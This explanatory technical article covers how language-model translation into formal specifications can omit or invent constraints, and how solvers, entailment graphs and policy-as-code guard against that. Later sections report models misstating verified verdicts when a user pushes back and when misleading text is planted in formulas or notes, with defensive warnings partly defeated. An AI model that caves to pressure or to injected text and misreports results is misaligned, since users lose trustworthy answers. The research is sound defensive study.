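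CORE-100 includes none of the models in the Opper polls, and its results date from July 2026. The polls covered only washing the car, so they don't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 would also tell someone to drive 50 metres for a gift card.

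## What a translation layer can guarantee to the reasoner after it

A correct solver guarantees that its answer follows from the specification, but not that the answer satisfies the original request, which the solver never receives. In the car wash example, a translation left out one line, so "walk" was a correct solution to the specification.

An unfaithful specification can still be useful because some of the solver's answers hold for the original request anyway. Which answers hold depends on whether the translator omitted constraints, invented them, or did both.

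### Which answers survive a translation error

Let *I* be the set of constraints the requester intended and *E* the set the translator extracted. Write Sol(*I*) and Sol(*E*) for the answers that meet every constraint in each set. Adding a constraint can remove answers but never create them, so

$$E \subseteq I \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Sol}(I) \subseteq \mathrm{Sol}(E), \qquad I \subseteq E \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Sol}(E) \subseteq \mathrm{Sol}(I).$$

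The left-hand formula applies to a translator that only omits constraints. Every acceptable answer is still a solution of *E*, but *E* may also have unacceptable solutions. So if *E* has no solution, neither does *I*, and whatever is true of every solution of *E* is true of every acceptable answer.

The right-hand formula covers a translator whose only errors are invented constraints. Every solution of *E* is acceptable, but *E* may exclude some acceptable answers. The solver may therefore be wrong when it reports no solution or proves that all answers have some property.

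| Errors in *E* | A returned solution | "No solution" | A proved consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only omissions | May be unacceptable | Correct | Correct |
| Only inventions | Acceptable | May be wrong | May be wrong |
| Both | May be unacceptable | May be wrong | May be wrong |

Take Ann and Bob's office, where everyone eats from 12 to 13 and 16 is the only acceptable start.

If the translation omits the lunch hour, the remaining slots are 12 and 16, and the solver may return 12, which is during lunch. But if Ann asks for a meeting before noon, the solver correctly returns `unsat`, because adding the lunch break couldn't open up a morning slot.

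If the translation adds a rule, absent from the request, that the meeting must end by 16:00, no start time is left and the solver wrongly reports that the meeting is impossible. If Bob then cancels his afternoon appointment, the specification accepts start times of 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00, which all suit everyone, but the solver can still "prove" that no meeting can start at 16:00.

Doing both leaves only 12. The solver returns 12, then returns `unsat` once someone excludes that hour, which proves that no other hour satisfies the constraints. In the real office, however, the only possible hour is 16.

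One wrong number can make a constraint both allow wrong answers and exclude right ones. If the translator copies Ann's busy hours as 10 to 13 instead of 9 to 12, the constraint allows a meeting at 9, when Ann is busy, and excludes one at 12, when she is free. Larger misreadings are likely to cause both errors too, and they are not rare. In an audit of Lean specifications, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 21 problems where the specification reflected a misreading of the whole task, compared with 10 where a constraint was too strict or too loose and 4 where a clause for an edge case was missing.

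*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula "sound" for a request if the user intends everything it admits, and "complete" if it admits everything the user intends. Software can't check either property, because only the user knows what they intend. Comparing two formulas is easier. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) describes a tool that decides whether a formula has a solution by working on weaker and stronger versions of it, and the tool can have a solver confirm which version implies which. If a weaker version has no solution, neither does the original, and any solution to a stronger version also solves the original.

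The derivation does not always hold outside yes-or-no constraints. A database query that omits `rtype = 'S'` still lists every school, along with some districts, but a count of those rows is too high, and an average could be too high or too low. The derivation also fails for default reasoning, where a new fact can cancel an old conclusion.

#### Which error to expect

In one set of failed translations from written requirements into temporal logic, omissions were much more common than additions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts 32 cases of missing content, 23 where the formula could be true even though something violated the requirement, and only 7 where the formula implied something the requirement didn't. (Some formulas had several errors.) A checker that uses such formulas will tend to pass faulty systems. But on everyday questions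 like the car wash, models invented constraints more often than they missed them, so a designer can't assume that either kind of error will always be more common.

Invented axioms do the most harm to proofs. Kim and colleagues compared GPT-5's one-pass translations with a two-stage version, in which the model sometimes added axioms while proving. Over three runs on FOLIO problems whose correct answer was "uncertain", GPT-5 wrongly proved a definite answer 13 times in one pass and 90 times in two stages. The added axioms probably account for many of the two-stage errors. Of the 105 additions that the researchers classified, 12 made the premises contradictory, which a solver can detect by checking the premises for consistency before it attempts the proof.

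### Choosing the safer direction

Someone who needs only one column of the table can try to confine errors to the other column. A company that enforces a security rule wants a formula that blocks everything harmful, even if it sometimes blocks something harmless. A customer who relies on the same rule should assume no more than the rule guarantees.

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, call a formula sufficient if everything that satisfies it also satisfies the statement, which makes it safe to enforce. They call it necessary if the statement guarantees it, which makes it safe to rely on. A sufficient formula may contain inventions but no omissions, and a necessary one the reverse. Their method, developed at AWS, looks for both in an "entailment graph". The search for a sufficient formula goes like this:

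1. A language model writes ten candidate formulas for the statement.
2. A solver groups the equivalent ones and works out which formulas imply which, from the strictest to the loosest.
3. The search starts with the strictest candidates and considers moving to a looser one. If *u* is the stricter formula and *v* the looser, the solver writes down the extra cases that *v* would admit, *v* ∧ ¬*u*.
4. A language model judges whether all those extra cases satisfy the statement in its context. The search moves on only if a majority of five votes says yes.

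Suppose one candidate formula for Ann and Bob's meeting includes the lunch line and another doesn't. The only difference is that the second also allows *s* = 12, so the model has to decide whether a meeting at 12 would be acceptable, which is much easier than judging whether a whole formula captures the request. If the context mentions that the office eats at 12, the model should reject that time, and the search keeps the lunch line.

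If the model wrongly says no, the formula stays stricter than necessary. Only a wrong yes can let an omission through. A second search runs from the loosest candidates towards the strictest to find what the statement guarantees. When the two searches don't meet, the solver can describe the gap between them as a formula, which shows what to ask the user.

One statement in the study requires all methods in an Amazon API Gateway stage to have logging enabled. A stage is a deployed version of a programming interface, and its methods are the operations it offers. Four of the ten candidates accepted a stage with no methods configured, and three required at least one method. These two versions differed only in that case. Majority vote would pick the lenient version, but the search kept the strict one, which was right because AWS treats a stage without any logging as a violation.

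#### Results on cloud security rules

Acar and Goldweber tested 64 properties of cloud resources. All ten candidates were equivalent for 44 of them, so the choice mattered only for the other 20. They established the right answers by deploying conforming and violating configurations on AWS. The third method in the table uses a language model to pick the candidate most consistent with the others, and the last queries the model about each candidate as a whole, without the graph.

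| Method | Matches the expert | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that the small questions helped, not just the extra model calls. The perfect safety record is weaker evidence because a method that fails 10% of the time would have no failures in 20 cases about one time in eight.

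In a larger study of 152 statements, the graph's formula was too loose in at least 13. Three of these came from wrong approvals. In two of them, the model accepted the setting "enabled" where AWS recognizes only "ENABLED". In the other ten, none of the candidates was strict enough. Acar and Goldweber report 98.0% safety because they count those ten as refusals to answer, but the program returned a formula each time, and counting those formulas as unsafe lowers the figure to 91.4%. The true figure may be lower, because they inspected only cases flagged by the same language model that had made the approvals.

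Those ten failures occur because the program assumes that the strictest candidates are good enough instead of testing them. In theory, the test would prevent a poor set of candidates from making the result unsafe, because the search would reject them all and report that it found nothing sufficient. Without the test, if none of the ten candidates for Ann and Bob mentioned lunch, the program could return the three stated constraints even though nobody had considered a meeting at 12.

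The researchers had Lean check their proofs, but the safety theorem assumes that the language model never approves a loosening it should reject. The theorem also needs a faithful formal reading of the statement to compare against, and Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that no proof can supply one. Safety in one direction is also easy to achieve by itself. Joining all ten candidates with "and" passed the larger study's automatic safety check on every statement, but it rejected many harmless configurations. The 18 exact matches out of 20 are therefore as important as the absence of unsafe results.

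### How small errors add up

If a translator gets each constraint right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all the constraints in a set of 20 right about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To get all 20 right 95% of the time, it would need about 99.7% accuracy on each.

The derivation above shows what remains in the other 33% of cases. Suppose half of the errors drop a constraint or make it too loose, and the other half make it too strict. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

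| Constraints | All right | Only omissions | Only inventions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.8% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 40.1% |

With 20 constraints, a returned solution is sure to be acceptable in about 82% of cases (the sum of the first and third percentages), and a report of "no solution" is sure to be correct equally often. With 100 constraints, both figures fall to about 37%. These are minimums, because a flawed specification can still happen to give the right answer. But they cover only constraints the translator attempted, and any unstated constraint it never considered adds to the risk of error.

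Real errors may not be independent. A translator that misreads one word can get every constraint that depends on it wrong, and errors that cluster this way leave more specifications free of errors than the same number of independent errors would. The closest measurement is in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which tested how well models obey several constraints while writing. Failures on different constraints were nearly unrelated, with a mean correlation of 0.067. Obeying constraints is a different task from translating them, so this offers only modest support for the simple multiplication.

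### Giving the constraints to a language model

Even if the translation is perfect, a language model that gets the constraints as text can return an answer that violates them, while a solver can't unless it has a bug.

A typical task in Vasileva's test is to write a short essay that avoids a certain letter, has exactly three paragraphs and includes three given words. Software checked every constraint. With eight constraints, the 15 models met about 41% of the individual ones but met all eight in only 5.7% of their responses. (If every model had a 41% chance of meeting each constraint, it would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The average mixes strong and weak models, which probably explains most of the difference.) Even GPT-5.5, which did best, failed more than half the time once there were seven constraints. Planning the response first didn't help, and correcting it afterwards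 or taking the best of five attempts gained only one or two constraints.

Few users care about avoiding a particular letter, and counting words is notoriously hard for language models. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a more natural task, drafting a document under constraints on its content and format. In some tasks, each constraint applied to one section of an outline, while in others there was no outline and every constraint applied to the whole text. A score of 1 means the model met all the constraints.

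| Model | Constraints tied to a section | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The models did worse on the whole text, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints. A language model graded the content and agreed only moderately with human graders, so small differences mean little. Still, a translation layer that feeds a language model should probably attach each constraint to the part of the answer it governs. That won't help with a constraint like a budget, which applies to a whole trip.

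These scores are averages over constraints. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time will meet all of 20 independent constraints only 36% of the time.

The better protection is to have software check the model's answer against the formal specification before anyone uses it. An answer that passes is guaranteed to satisfy the specification, just as a solver's would be, whatever reasoning produced it. If the model reports that no hour works, a solver still has to confirm it.

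### From the verdict to the sentence

A language model can still misreport a checked verdict to the user, which Huang and Deng call the narration gap.

Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters received small formulas. Each formula encoded a search for a counterexample to some property, so `unsat` means the property holds and `sat` means it fails. A solver had already decided each formula, and a separate check had confirmed the verdict. The models only had to repeat the verdict and state what it meant.

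Under neutral conditions, the models got only four of 240 conclusions wrong, and all four errors came from Llama 3.1 8B. In a related test of four of the models, a user claimed to have worked out the opposite conclusion by hand. Llama then contradicted the verified verdict 62% of the time, Qwen 23%, Gemma 17% and gpt-oss never.

The largest failures came when someone planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside the verdict, as could happen with material from a web page or a stranger's document. The models then reported the opposite conclusion in 61% of cases on average, ranging from 28% for Qwen to 91% for gpt-oss. A warning to treat the formula and notes as untrusted cut the average to 14%, but text written with the warning in mind raised it again to as much as 43%.

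In over half of the wrong answers, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion from it. A program that checks only whether an answer repeats the verdict correctly would pass these answers.

Huang and Deng's remedy is to have ordinary code draw the conclusion instead of the model. The code maps `unsat` to "the property holds" and `sat` to "the property fails", so planted text can't change the conclusion. For Ann and Bob, the code would insert 16 into a fixed sentence about when the meeting starts. This works only for what can be computed from the verdict. If Ann asks *why* 12 is impossible, a model may have to write the explanation, and nothing certifies that text.

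The experiment used small models that run on a laptop, and larger ones may resist planted text better. But fixed wording is so easy to use that there is little reason to rely on that resistance when the conclusion matters.

### What the layer provides, and what it takes on trust

Even an imperfect translation lets software find contradictions among the constraints before anyone acts on them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline from the company Sondera that turns written policies into rules in Cedar, a language for deciding which actions to permit. Automatic checks look for malformed rules, rules that conflict and rules that have no effect, and return these errors to the language model to fix.

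The specification can also serve as a record: Mondl and colleagues label each rule with its source, so a reviewer who objects to a rule can look up the passage behind it. A fixed specification makes verdicts repeatable, since a formula that has no solution today will have none tomorrow. The solver may still return different allowed values on different days, such as 12 and then 16, or run out of time on a slow machine. Translation isn't repeatable in this way. In Acar and Goldweber's study, ten attempts to translate each property gave formulas with different meanings for 20 of the 64 properties, so a system should store the reviewed specification instead of translating the text again.

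Software can enforce reviewed rules outside the model, so a persuasive prompt can't override them. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a medical-records agent. In 49 runs, the prompts were designed to provoke violations and earlier hand-written safeguards were already in place. Rules written in Cedar blocked 42 of these runs, and in the other seven the agent hadn't tried to change a record.

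On ordinary tasks with the same safeguards, however, the rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Two rules that triggered especially often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing. These rules may follow the policy exactly, but an agent that can rarely write to a record is of little use to a hospital. The study measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not whether the agent could still do its job. Mondl and colleagues warn that rules this restrictive lead developers to switch the protection off.

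A specification can't guarantee that the facts it contains are true, and valid reasoning from false facts can reach false conclusions. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) applied their method to 228 statements about medicines, from which 712 more followed. The inferred statements included the false claims that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. Their system caught such errors by asking a language model separately whether it could confirm each basic claim and whether it could refute it, which turned up 92 contradictions. This works for published medical knowledge, but it wouldn't help with an out-of-date entry in Bob's calendar.

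The layer also cannot show that its list of constraints is complete. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies this as the main limit on verifying what AI agents do, ahead of the power of the verification software. In the studies it covers, models write grammatical formulas over 90% of the time, but errors of meaning persist even when the system asks the user for clarification. Independent translators and tests of faithfulness make a missing constraint less likely, but a solver that receives three constraints about Ann and Bob cannot detect that there should have been four.
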